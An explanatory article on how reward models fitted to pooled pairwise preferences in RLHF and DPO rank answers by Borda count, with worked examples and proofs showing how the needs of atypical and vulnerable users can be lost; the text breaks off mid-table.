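# How Pooled Reward Models Can Hide the Needs of Atypical and Vulnerable Users

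## How pooled preferences become one reward, and whose needs can be lost

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers of AI assistants use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect judgments of answers from a pool of annotators, fit a reward model to those judgments, and train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. One model serves the whole pool, so an answer gets the same score whoever is asking. When annotators want different things for reasons that the data do not record, fitting one score resolves their disagreement, usually in a way that nobody chose. An answer that a few people badly need can score lower than one that many people slightly prefer.

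### From comparisons to a score

RLHF for assistants took its familiar form in OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. The reward model learned from these pairs to predict which of two answers the contractors would prefer. In the last stage, the assistant answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the assistant's answers close to those it would have given before this stage, because a reward model's scores are less reliable for text unlike the answers it was trained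 on.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example of how preferences can differ. A user writes in a panic about a presentation the next day. One answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through before resting. Sensible people could choose either, because there is no single correct answer. Lambert notes that RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Developers also train on worked examples and on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training mostly handles style and subtle wishes that are hard to quantify, and these are also where people have the most room to differ.

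### What the formula assumes about disagreement

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The probability that an answer is chosen depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, a gap of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring answer about three chances in four, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95 in 100. To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log *P*(chosen answer over rejected answer), which grows as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the chosen answer's.

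The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each answer has one underlying score, the same for everybody, and that people's choices depart from the scores by chance, more often when two scores are close. Suppose three-quarters of the choices favour answer A over answer B. The best-fitting gap between their scores is 1.1 whether every annotator leans mildly towards A and sometimes wavers, or three-quarters of the annotators always want A and the rest always want B. The gap is still 1.1 if answer A would seriously harm that remaining quarter. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) makes the related point that the model gives how likely people are to prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it.

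*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting judgments as noisy readings of a common truth. This is a fair approximation where people largely agree, and the survey acknowledges that the method has worked well on such tasks. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the method treated a good deal of disagreement as noise.

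Later steps can enlarge the majority's advantage. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues set out, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e* raised to the product of its score and a strength setting. If answers A and B start out equally likely and A scores 1.1 higher, then at a strength of 1 the assistant gives A three times as often as B, which matches the division among the annotators. At a strength of 5, it gives A about 243 times as often. The survey also reports that many prominent developers reduce several people's judgments of a pair to a majority vote before fitting any model, so the reward model never receives the minority's choices.

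Some developers train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In the idealised solution, the factor by which training on a reward changes an answer's probability determines that reward, up to a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the assistant until its own probabilities fit the annotators' choices. This removes the need for a reward model and a reinforcement learning stage, but keeps the assumption about disagreement. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) builds on the same substitution and, as its title indicates, treats the match between the two methods as conditional. The Bradley–Terry formula that both methods use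 matters more to whose needs get lost than the difference between them.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave the problem a general name. Hidden context is any information that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. In their notation, the value of an answer *a* is *u*(*a*, *z*), where *z* stands for whatever is hidden, while the reward model has to learn a score that depends on *a* alone. They count four sources:

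- **Different people.** Developers usually pool comparisons anonymously, so the reward model has no way to tell which annotator made which choice.
- **Different instructions.** In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful answer in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A model fitted to both halves does not receive the question that the annotator was answering.
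- **Unrecorded circumstances.** An annotator's income or health can shape a choice, and so can something as slight as the day of the week.
- **Noisy judgment.** People misjudge how much they value an answer, and their errors vary from one occasion to the next.

Annotators can interpret the same instruction differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They also question whether noise in annotators' answers is harmless. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the wording or order of the options can sway them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested for this in two human feedback datasets. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on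 whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been random error that cancels out, removing those annotators should have changed the results much less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical example. A company builds an assistant to help secondary-school students with college admissions and trains it on customer feedback, which includes whether customers prefer to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, or other content. Most customers come from high-income families and cannot use the grant, so they prefer the other content, and training makes the assistant mention the grant less often. The answers get slightly better for most students, but low-income students lose information they rely on to work out how to afford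 college.

Everyone in the story answers honestly, but the data record a wealthy student's mild impatience and a poor student's need as one choice each. If the company had supplied each student's income along with the question, the reward model could have learned that the value of the information depends on income. The same researchers prove that without that input, the fitted scores follow Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others, averaged over voters. The company never chose this rule and may not know that it is using a voting rule at all.

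Pooling can also produce an outcome that suits nobody. *AllotNet* (2026), which proposes a model of moral judgments about humanitarian aid, applies the result on hidden context to both RLHF and DPO. It warns that one reward fitted to judgments from many cultures could produce a rule for sharing aid that none of those cultures holds.

### Atypical, vulnerable and dependent users

The low-income student is at a disadvantage in more than one way. One is being atypical, which means having needs that differ from those of most annotators. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user whose preferences on formality, level of detail and communication style are all in the minority, so the assistant gets all three wrong. This is tiresome for the user but may not harm them.

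A bad answer is more likely to harm a vulnerable user, or is harder for them to recover from. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has congestive heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. A careless answer about breathlessness could harm this person far more than it would harm a healthy 40-year-old. The two may still prefer the same answer, in which case the vulnerable user is not atypical and the majority's choice serves both. But the pooled score does not show how much worse a mistake would be for the vulnerable user.

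A dependent user relies heavily on an assistant and has few alternatives. Xu and colleagues cite documented cases in which companion chatbots eased suicidal thoughts among students who had no one else to talk to. If retraining changes how such a chatbot replies, these students have no friends or therapist to turn to instead. The student in the Pell Grant story is both atypical among the customers and vulnerable, and is also dependent if the school has no admissions counsellor.

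Vulnerability itself has several origins. Xu and colleagues adopt a distinction drawn by the philosophers Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds:

| Kind of vulnerability | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | The human condition | Susceptibility to illness, dependence on care |
| Situational | A person's circumstances | Poverty, bereavement, isolation |
| Pathogenic | The response that was meant to help | Comfort that deepens dependency |

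Training on comparisons is poorly suited to addressing pathogenic vulnerability. Xu and colleagues argue that the harm in emotionally close conversations comes from a long series of small affirmations, each warm and reasonable on its own. An annotator comparing two replies to one message has good reason to pick the warmer one, but that choice does not reflect what a hundred such replies might do to an isolated person. Their article is a philosophical argument and does not measure how often this harm occurs.

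Xu and colleagues also follow the bioethicist Luna in holding that vulnerability comes in layers that can appear and disappear. A person who is not vulnerable in January may be so in March after a diagnosis or a lost job. If a developer recorded each annotator's age or income and gave it to the reward model, these fixed labels would miss people who were recently bereaved and might go on marking others as fragile long after their situation had changed. Xu and colleagues would still use group membership as one piece of evidence among several, because some risks, particularly to children, often do not show up in a conversation.

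### Three ways a need can vanish

InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and they could not see the context in which those prompts arose. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor might therefore misread what the user wanted, and that their contractors did not represent everyone who would use the system or be affected by it. Surveys are needed to establish who does this work and how they differ from the people who rely on assistants most. But if no annotator has a particular need or thinks of it on someone else's behalf, the reward model's scores will not reflect it, and collecting more comparisons from the same people will not change that.

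**The person was asked and outvoted.** This happens to the low-income students in the Pell Grant story. It can happen even when the records show no disagreement about a particular answer. To save money, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, so nobody's choice was outvoted on those items. But the reward model generalises from many people's choices across similar prompts, and a lone dissent can look like an error. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give that group's annotators more weight. A more varied pool does not by itself prevent the loss. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that methods that attend to diversity can still collapse several acceptable answers into one target.

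**The person was asked, but the choice did not express the need.** Suppose that a low-income student in the same story has never heard of the Pell Grant and marks down the paragraph about it as clutter. The grant exists for students like this one, but the vote still counts against including that paragraph. Giving low-income students more weight would then make the problem worse. Philosophers dispute how far any choice can represent a need, but some of these failures are ordinary measurement errors, and a few can be detected. Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking annotators the same question twice, or in different words, to find answers that don't reflect a stable preference. This check does not work on an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that person's choices are consistent even though they never express a need for emotional support.

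## The proof that pooled comparisons rank answers by Borda count

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the Borda count in 18th-century France. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point from that voter for every rival ranked below it. The candidate with the most points wins. Annotators who compare answers two at a time never rank all the answers, but adding up an answer's wins over each of its rivals gives the same total. Under ideal conditions, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers in exactly the order of these totals.

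### The theorem and its assumptions

Let *P*(*a* ≻ *b*) be the share of comparisons between answers *a* and *b* in which the annotator chose *a*, taken over the whole pool. With *n* answers, the Borda count of *a* is its average share against the others:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

An answer that nearly always wins has a Borda count near 1, and one that nearly always loses has a count near 0. In exact terms, the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues is that the fitted scores *r* follow the same order:

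$$r(a) > r(b) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad B(a) > B(b)$$

The paper's own definition also counts each answer as tied with itself. This pulls every Borda count slightly towards one half but does not change the order.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, so that the shares are known exactly, and that the developer draws pairs uniformly at random from a fixed set of answers. It also assumes an unrestricted reward function, one that can give any answer any score without affecting the others. The researchers usually add a small penalty on large scores, called regularisation, because otherwise a best fit may not exist. For instance, if one answer always beats another, the fit can keep improving as the gap between their scores grows without limit.

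The theorem does not require people to choose in the way the Bradley–Terry formula describes. Only the shares matter, whatever lies behind them.

Real datasets do not meet these conditions. Developers often collect only one comparison for each pair of answers, and a neural network cannot adjust one answer's score without changing others. The theorem identifies the ranking that would optimize the training objective without these limits.

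### The proof

The shortest version of the argument appears in the survey by Halpern and colleagues. It starts from the penalty that the fit pays for a pair of answers *a* and *c*. If *σ*(*x*) stands for the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a score gap *x*, the predicted share for *a* is *σ*(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*c*)). Raising *r*(*a*) slightly changes the penalty at the rate

$$\sigma(r(a) - r(c)) - P(a \succ c)$$

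which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the best fit, no small change to *r*(*a*) can lower the total penalty, so these differences must add up to zero over all of *a*'s rivals. Mathematicians call this the first-order condition:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r(a) - r(c)) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The right-hand side is *a*'s Borda count multiplied by *n* − 1. The best fit therefore predicts the correct total of wins for every answer, but it usually can't match every pairwise share. With ten answers, for example, it has only ten scores to fit 45 shares.

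The second step compares answers with one another. Adding *σ*(0) = ½ to the left-hand side, as if *a* had also been compared with itself, makes the sum run over every answer in the set. The sum then equals *f*(*r*(*a*)), where *f*(*t*) = Σ *σ*(*t* − *r*(*c*)). The function *f* is the same for all answers and always increases with *t*, so one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

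The argument still holds with regularisation. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the regularised fit solves a similar set of equations, in which each answer's actual average win rate equals its predicted rate plus a small multiple of its score. Both terms rise with the score, so the fit still ranks answers by Borda count.

The first-order condition is much older than reward models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. Daniels restated it in 1969 and Jech in 1983. These authors all assumed that contest results followed the Bradley–Terry formula. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues wrote about the link between Zermelo's ranking and Borda voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to judgments that depend on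 hidden context, and they also credit related work by Rajkumar and Agarwal from 2014.

### The Pell Grant in numbers

The story about college admissions becomes easier to analyse with some figures, which are invented for illustration. Say that 80% of users come from high-income families and lose 1 unit of benefit when an answer includes information about the Pell Grant. The other 20% come from low-income families and gain 20 units. The average effect of including the information is

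$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = +3.2$$

so a developer who wanted the greatest average utility, meaning the benefit averaged over all users, would include it. But if everyone picks the answer that is better for them, the answer with the information wins only 20% of its comparisons against the answer without it. The fitted score gap is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, and training pushes the assistant towards leaving the information out.

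If the low-income students' gain increases from 20 to 2,000, the average benefit rises from 3.2 to 399.2. The gap in scores stays at −1.39, because each low-income student still contributes one choice in the same direction.

Comparisons can capture some of the intensity of people's preferences if people don't always choose the answer they prefer. Procaccia and colleagues model annotators who each choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own scores. Under that model, a high-income student who loses 1 unit would still choose the answer with the grant about 27% of the time, and a low-income student who gains 20 would choose it almost every time. The answer then wins about 42% of comparisons, which is closer to a majority but still a loss. A gain of 2,000 would make no visible difference, because the low-income students already choose the answer nearly 100% of the time.

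### Percentiles in place of benefits

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an identity that explains how intensity drops out. Let *u*(*a*, *z*) again be the value of answer *a* to someone whose hidden context is *z*. For each *z*, let *F*<sub>z</sub>(*x*) be the share of answers worth less than *x* to that person, with ties counting half. This is the cumulative distribution of the person's utilities, and it converts a benefit into a percentile. When each answer counts as tying with itself,

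$$B(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[F_z(u(a,z))\right]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over people. Average utility is 𝔼[*u*(*a*, *z*)], the same expression without *F*<sub>z</sub>. Borda count is therefore also an average over people, but it averages how highly each person places an answer among the alternatives, not how much good the answer does them.

Percentiles compress the differences between extreme values. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, an answer two standard deviations better than average is at about the 98th percentile, and an answer four standard deviations better is only about two points higher. No benefit, however large, can lift an answer past the 100th percentile. Similarly, at the low end, an answer that would badly harm someone has a percentile only slightly lower than one that this person merely dislikes.

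The conversion also magnifies small differences. A high-income student may find a hundred answers almost equally good, but the best still gets a percentile near 100 and the worst gets one near 0. The Pell Grant example has only two answers, so the wealthy student's loss of 1 and the poor student's gain of 20 both become one step between last place and first.

This flattening is sometimes desirable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Ranking answers by average utility would let a small group with very strong wishes override everyone else, whether they wanted financial aid advice or something harmful. Ranking by percentiles prevents this, but it also gives no extra weight to someone in serious need.

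### When the order matches average utility

Borda count and average utility rank answers in the same order under some conditions. An answer's value to one person may differ from its average value over everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two orders match if these differences are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. They also require a mild condition that rules out unusual distributions, which uniform and bell-shaped noise both satisfy. If annotators differ only through this kind of noise, ranking answers by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by average benefit.

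A need that only a few people have breaks these conditions. Information about the Pell Grant is worth much more to some students than to others, while a general paragraph about application deadlines may be worth about the same to all of them, so the departures do not follow one distribution. They are also not independent, because a student who benefits from one answer about the grant will probably benefit from another.

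An experiment by the same researchers shows how much the two orders can differ. They numbered the answers from 0 to 1. Each answer below 0.8 was worth its number to everyone, while each answer from 0.8 upwards was worth twice its number to half of the people and nothing to the other half. Every answer's average value therefore equalled its number, and answer 1 was the best. When the researchers trained a neural network on comparisons, its scores closely followed Borda count rather than average value. The learned score peaked just before 0.8, where people began to differ, as the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment* describes. The Borda formula ranks answer 1 level with answer 0.45, which has less than half its average value.

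It might seem that the two orders can differ only when a majority prefers the worse answer, as in the Pell Grant example. Siththaranjan and colleagues disprove this with three answers:

| Answer | Value to users | Average utility | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% and 60% | 0.60 |
| *b* | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% and 90% | 0.65 |
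| *c* | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% and 10% | 0.25 |

These Borda counts leave out each answer's tie with itself. In every pair, the majority chooses the answer with the higher average utility, but *b* still ranks first because it beats *c* so often. Solving the first-order condition for these numbers shows that the reward model predicts that *a* beats *b* 46% of the time and *c* 74% of the time, when both true figures are 60%. The errors cancel, so the total for *a* is correct at 120%, but the order of *a* and *b* is wrong by both average utility and majority preference.

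In this case the fitted order is arguably better for the minority, because answer *a* gives 40% of people nothing, while answer *b* gives everyone something. The gap between Borda count and average utility can therefore help or hurt a minority.

The gap arises because comparisons alone cannot, in general, recover average utility when there is hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if people could report each answer's value to them as a number, fitting a score to those numbers by least squares would recover average utility even with hidden context.

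### Why Borda count is not majority rule

Pooling works as majority rule when there are only two answers, because the answer with the higher Borda count is the one that most people chose. People often describe pooling this way in general, but the description can be wrong when there are three or more answers.

Suppose there are three answers to the question about paying for college. Answer A leaves out the Pell Grant, answer B mentions it in a sentence, and answer C explains it at length. 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, so majority rule picks A. But B, the compromise that nobody ranks last, beats C in every comparison and A in 40% of them. B's average is 70% and A's is 60%, so Borda count picks B.

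Even when the reward function is unrestricted, Borda count lacks the property that Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call pairwise majority consistency. A rule with this property must return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers. An answer does well if most people find it better than most alternatives, even if few people love it, and a polarising answer does badly. Critics have long complained that this rewards blandness. A broadly acceptable answer may be enough for atypical users if it contains some of what they need, as B does. But if every answer that helps them annoys most other people, none of those answers will rank well.

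A larger majority can overcome the effect. If 80% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 20% rank them B, C, A, then A wins an average of 80% of its comparisons and B wins 60%, so Borda count picks A.

### How the set of answers changes the result

An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. In the 80/20 case, suppose the developer adds four near-copies of answer C, each explaining the grant at length in slightly different words. Nobody's opinion has changed, but B now wins every comparison against five versions of C, and its average win rate rises to 87%. A still wins 80% of the time against each of the other answers, so B moves into first place.

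| Annotators | A's average | B's average | Borda count picks | Majority rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% rank A, B, C; 40% rank B, C, A | 60% | 70% | B | A |
| 80% rank A, B, C; 20% rank B, C, A | 80% | 60% | A | A |
| 80/20, with four near-copies of C | 80% | 87% | B | A |

The low-income students in this illustration get the information they need because the developer happened to include several long-winded answers about the grant. If the developer had added near-copies of an answer that was better for the majority, the low-income students might not have gotten that information.

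Voting theorists call near-identical options clones, and they call a rule independent of clones if adding a clone never changes the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that Borda count badly violates this property, and that the property matters more for chatbots than for choosing a restaurant because two chatbot answers are often almost the same. Halpern and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that covers any way of drawing the answers, where each answer's Borda count is its chance of beating a rival drawn in the same way. Developers usually draw answers from a language model, which tends to produce many wordings of the same few replies, so how often the model repeats a reply affects the scores of all the others.

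Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-copies, and they illustrate this with a small experiment. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original dataset gave descriptions about romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies, descriptions about art scored highest. The researchers say that the study does not show how common near-copies are in practice.

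They propose weighting each answer by how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and an answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer. Near-copies split one region between them, so adding another changes little. In the Paris experiment, the weighted scores stayed roughly the same when the copies were added. Halpern and colleagues note that someone must still decide what counts as similar.

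Removing the influence of copies does not necessarily help a minority. If A, B and C have equal weights and the five versions of C share C's weight, A wins the 80/20 case again, and the low-income students lose the information about the grant.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers who reduce each pair to a majority vote before fitting a reward model end up with a different voting rule, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. It ranks each answer by how many rivals it beats by majority. In the 60/40 case, A beats both rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first and B no longer benefits from being broadly acceptable.

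The size of each majority also stops mattering, so a pair that splits annotators 51 to 49 counts the same as one on which they all agree. Near-copies of C cannot displace A, because a majority prefers A to each of them. But the minority now has no influence on any pair it loses, so "majority rule" is an accurate description after this step.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer who knows the share of choices for every pair of answers can calculate either Borda count or the Copeland rule, so choosing between them requires no new data. They suggest learning these shares first and deciding on a rule afterwards. The shares are not enough to calculate some other rules, such as counting first places, because two pools can have identical shares for every pair but different numbers of people who rank each answer first. Among rules that award points by place in a ranking, Borda count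 is essentially the only one that a developer can calculate from pairwise shares.

### Reasons to misreport

Under Borda count, annotators can sometimes get the result they want by lying about their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues apply this well-known point from voting theory to preference training. In the 60/40 case, the majority's favourite, A, loses to B. If everyone in the majority claims to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's average falls from 70% to 40% while A's stays at 60%, and A wins. A also wins if only slightly more than a third of the majority pretend to prefer C to B.

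The annotators' false choices between B and C are enough, even if they judge every pair that includes A correctly, because B's score depends on how it does against every rival. Using public data, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that misreported votes and added copies can also shift leaderboards that rank language models with the Bradley–Terry formula.

The incentive to lie matters most when annotators have a stake in the assistant's behaviour and some idea of how others will choose. An organised group of customers could have both, while a paid contractor who judges unfamiliar prompts may have neither. The example shows that lying can help a majority take away a compromise that a minority relies on.

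### What changes when the reward function is restricted

A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score also changes the scores of others. Ge and colleagues study a simple version, in which a language model turns each answer into a list of numbers and the reward model scores the answer by a weighted sum of those numbers, using weights it has learned. They prove that such a linear reward model can score one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

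This cannot happen with an unrestricted reward function. If everyone prefers *a* to *b*, then anyone who ranks *b* above some third answer also ranks *a* above it. Answer *a* therefore does at least as well as *b* against every other answer and beats *b* directly, so its Borda count is higher.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why the guarantee fails. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction adds a penalty for the comparisons that went the other way. Disagreement therefore limits how far apart the scores can be, and the fit separates answers where doing so reduces the total penalty most. Common kinds of comparison have more influence on the result, as do comparisons between answers with very different features. In one of the paper's constructions, two groups disagree about every pair except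 one, and the two answers in that pair have almost identical features. Misordering the unanimous pair adds very little to the total penalty, so the fit favors the disputed pairs and puts the unanimous one in the wrong order.

More flexible reward functions do not entirely remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and limits on their weights. The counterexamples need more answers as the function becomes more flexible, from eight for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

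Switching to majority labels does not restore unanimity either. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that produces a linear reward from majority preferences alone must sometimes reverse a unanimous choice. They avoid this with a rule that imposes unanimity as a constraint and then applies a version of the Copeland rule. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the trade-offs of imposing such requirements. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method and change the data. They show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair.

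These failures all come from constructed examples, and the proofs do not show how often they occur in deployed reward models. Halpern and colleagues add that perfect unanimity is rare in practice and that many developers train the features along with the weights, which the linear model leaves out. But the limited-budget explanation suggests a particular risk for atypical users. If only a handful of comparisons concern a rare illness, getting them right does little to improve the overall fit, so the model may get them wrong even if every annotator chose the answer that a patient would need.

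## What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal, and what that costs users

A developer can repair some of these failures by choosing another voting rule, reweighting near-copies or constraining the reward function, but none of these steps adds information to the data. An anonymous comparison records only which of two answers somebody chose, so populations with opposite needs can produce identical records.

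### Two populations that make the same choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues state this limit as a theorem. It covers any method that learns scores from comparisons and always gives the same scores for the same data. For each such method, there is some population with hidden context for which it ranks the answers differently than their average utility would, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.

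The proof needs two answers and two populations. Answer *a* is worth nothing to anybody, and answer *b* divides people into halves:

| Population | Value of *b* to one half | Value of *b* to the other half | Average value of *b* | Share who choose *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | −1 | +1 | 50% |
| Second | +1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

Everyone chooses the answer that is worth more to them, so half of each population chooses *b*. The two datasets have the same statistics, so the method has to give the same scores for both. It is wrong about the second population if it ranks *b* above *a*, and wrong about the first if it does not.

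The Pell Grant example has the same problem. The information wins 20% of its comparisons whether low-income students gain 20 from it or only 0.1, but if they gain 0.1, including it would lower the average benefit by 0.78.

### How hesitation carries intensity

The theorem assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. If each person instead chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values, as in Procaccia and colleagues' model, how often they choose an answer gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. In the two populations above, someone who gains 3 from *b* chooses it about 95% of the time, and someone who loses 1 still chooses it 27% of the time. Answer *b* then wins 61% of comparisons in the first population and 39% in the second, so a method could distinguish the two populations.

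The effect is weaker for the Pell Grant. These are the win rates for including the information when 80% of students lose by it and 20% gain:

| Loss to each high-income student | Gain to each low-income student | Average effect | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.4 | 39.1% |
| 1 | 5 | +0.2 | 41.4% |
| 1 | 20 | +3.2 | 41.5% |
| 1 | 2,000 | +399.2 | 41.5% |
| 0.1 | 20 | +3.9 | 58.0% |

Raising the low-income students' gain above 5 barely changes the result, because they already choose the information almost every time. The result depends much more on the high-income students' loss. If they lose only 0.1, they are nearly indifferent and choose the information 47.5% of the time, which is enough for it to win overall. It stops winning when their loss reaches 0.51.

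If the low-income students each gain 20, including the information raises the average benefit as long as the majority lose less than 5 each, but it wins most comparisons only if they lose less than 0.51 each. For a group of 2% with the same gain, the two thresholds are about 0.41 and 0.04. In both cases, the limit on the majority's loss is about ten times lower for winning most comparisons than for raising the average benefit.

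More noise in users' choices can bring the scores closer to average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes two equally common types of user and three answers. The first answer is worth 6 to one type and 3 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 9, and the third is worth 4 to both. The second answer has the highest average, but with ordinary Bradley–Terry noise the first gets the highest score. If the noise doubles, which halves the effect of each gap in value on users' choices, the second answer scores higher than the first.

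Inferring how much people care from how much they hesitate can misrepresent vulnerable users. It treats a decisive choice as a sign of strong preference, so a person who is exhausted or struggles to read two long answers appears not to mind. The inference also assumes that people hesitate in the way the formula describes, and Ghafouri and colleagues' results on inconsistent annotators give reason to doubt that.

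### Why noise does not settle the matter

Even if everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, different populations can produce the same data. At the tipping point in the Pell Grant example, 20% of students gain 20 and 80% lose 0.51. The information wins half of its comparisons, and its average effect is about +3.6. If the signs are reversed, so that 20% lose 20 and 80% gain 0.51, the information still wins half of its comparisons, but its average effect is about −3.6.

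Procaccia and colleagues extended the impossibility theorem to Bradley–Terry choices. Shirali and colleagues proved a version for any model in which a small change in an answer's value only slightly changes the chance that someone chooses it. In one proof, they multiply everyone's benefits by 100 and then add 99 completely indifferent people for each original person. The average value of every answer stays the same, but at least 99% of the choices are now coin flips.

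As the multiple grows, the data become arbitrarily close to coin flips, whatever the original ranking was. So no method can reliably find the right ranking from a number of comparisons that depends only on the averages, because the data could be almost entirely random. The diluted population is an extreme version of a rare, serious need, where a handful of people have an enormous stake in the answer and everyone else has none.

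### How much users can lose on average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method's choice can fall short, which the impossibility theorems leave open. They use distortion, a concept from voting theory. It compares the highest average utility a developer could achieve if it knew every user's true values with the average utility a training method delivers. A method's distortion is the largest ratio of the first to the second in any population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2.5 means that users may get only 40% of the achievable average.

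In their model, each user places a value between 0 and 1 on each answer and chooses between answers *x* and *y* with noise:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

The parameter *β* sets how reliably users pick the answer that is worth more to them. At *β* = 1, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 73% of the time, and at *β* = 5 about 99.3% of the time. Since no value can exceed 1, *β* also depends on how much the person with the most at stake can gain. To fit the Pell Grant example to this scale, we divide every benefit by 20 and set *β* to 20. The answer with the information is then worth 1 to low-income students and 0 to the rest, for an average of 0.2. The answer without it is worth 0.05 to high-income students and 0 to low-income students, for an average of 0.04. A method that leaves the information out therefore provides a fifth of the average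 value it could.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. For large *β* this is close to *β*/2.

The proof hides one valuable answer among many others. Suppose that *β* = 5 and about 2.5% of users value a special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak opposite preference then cancel out, so every pair of answers splits the comparisons evenly. The special answer's average value is about 2.5 times that of any other, but a method that sees only these comparisons can only guess which answer it is.

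The bound is low when people hesitate a lot and grows as they become more decisive:

| *β* | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Share of the best average that users keep | Most that RLHF's distortion can be |
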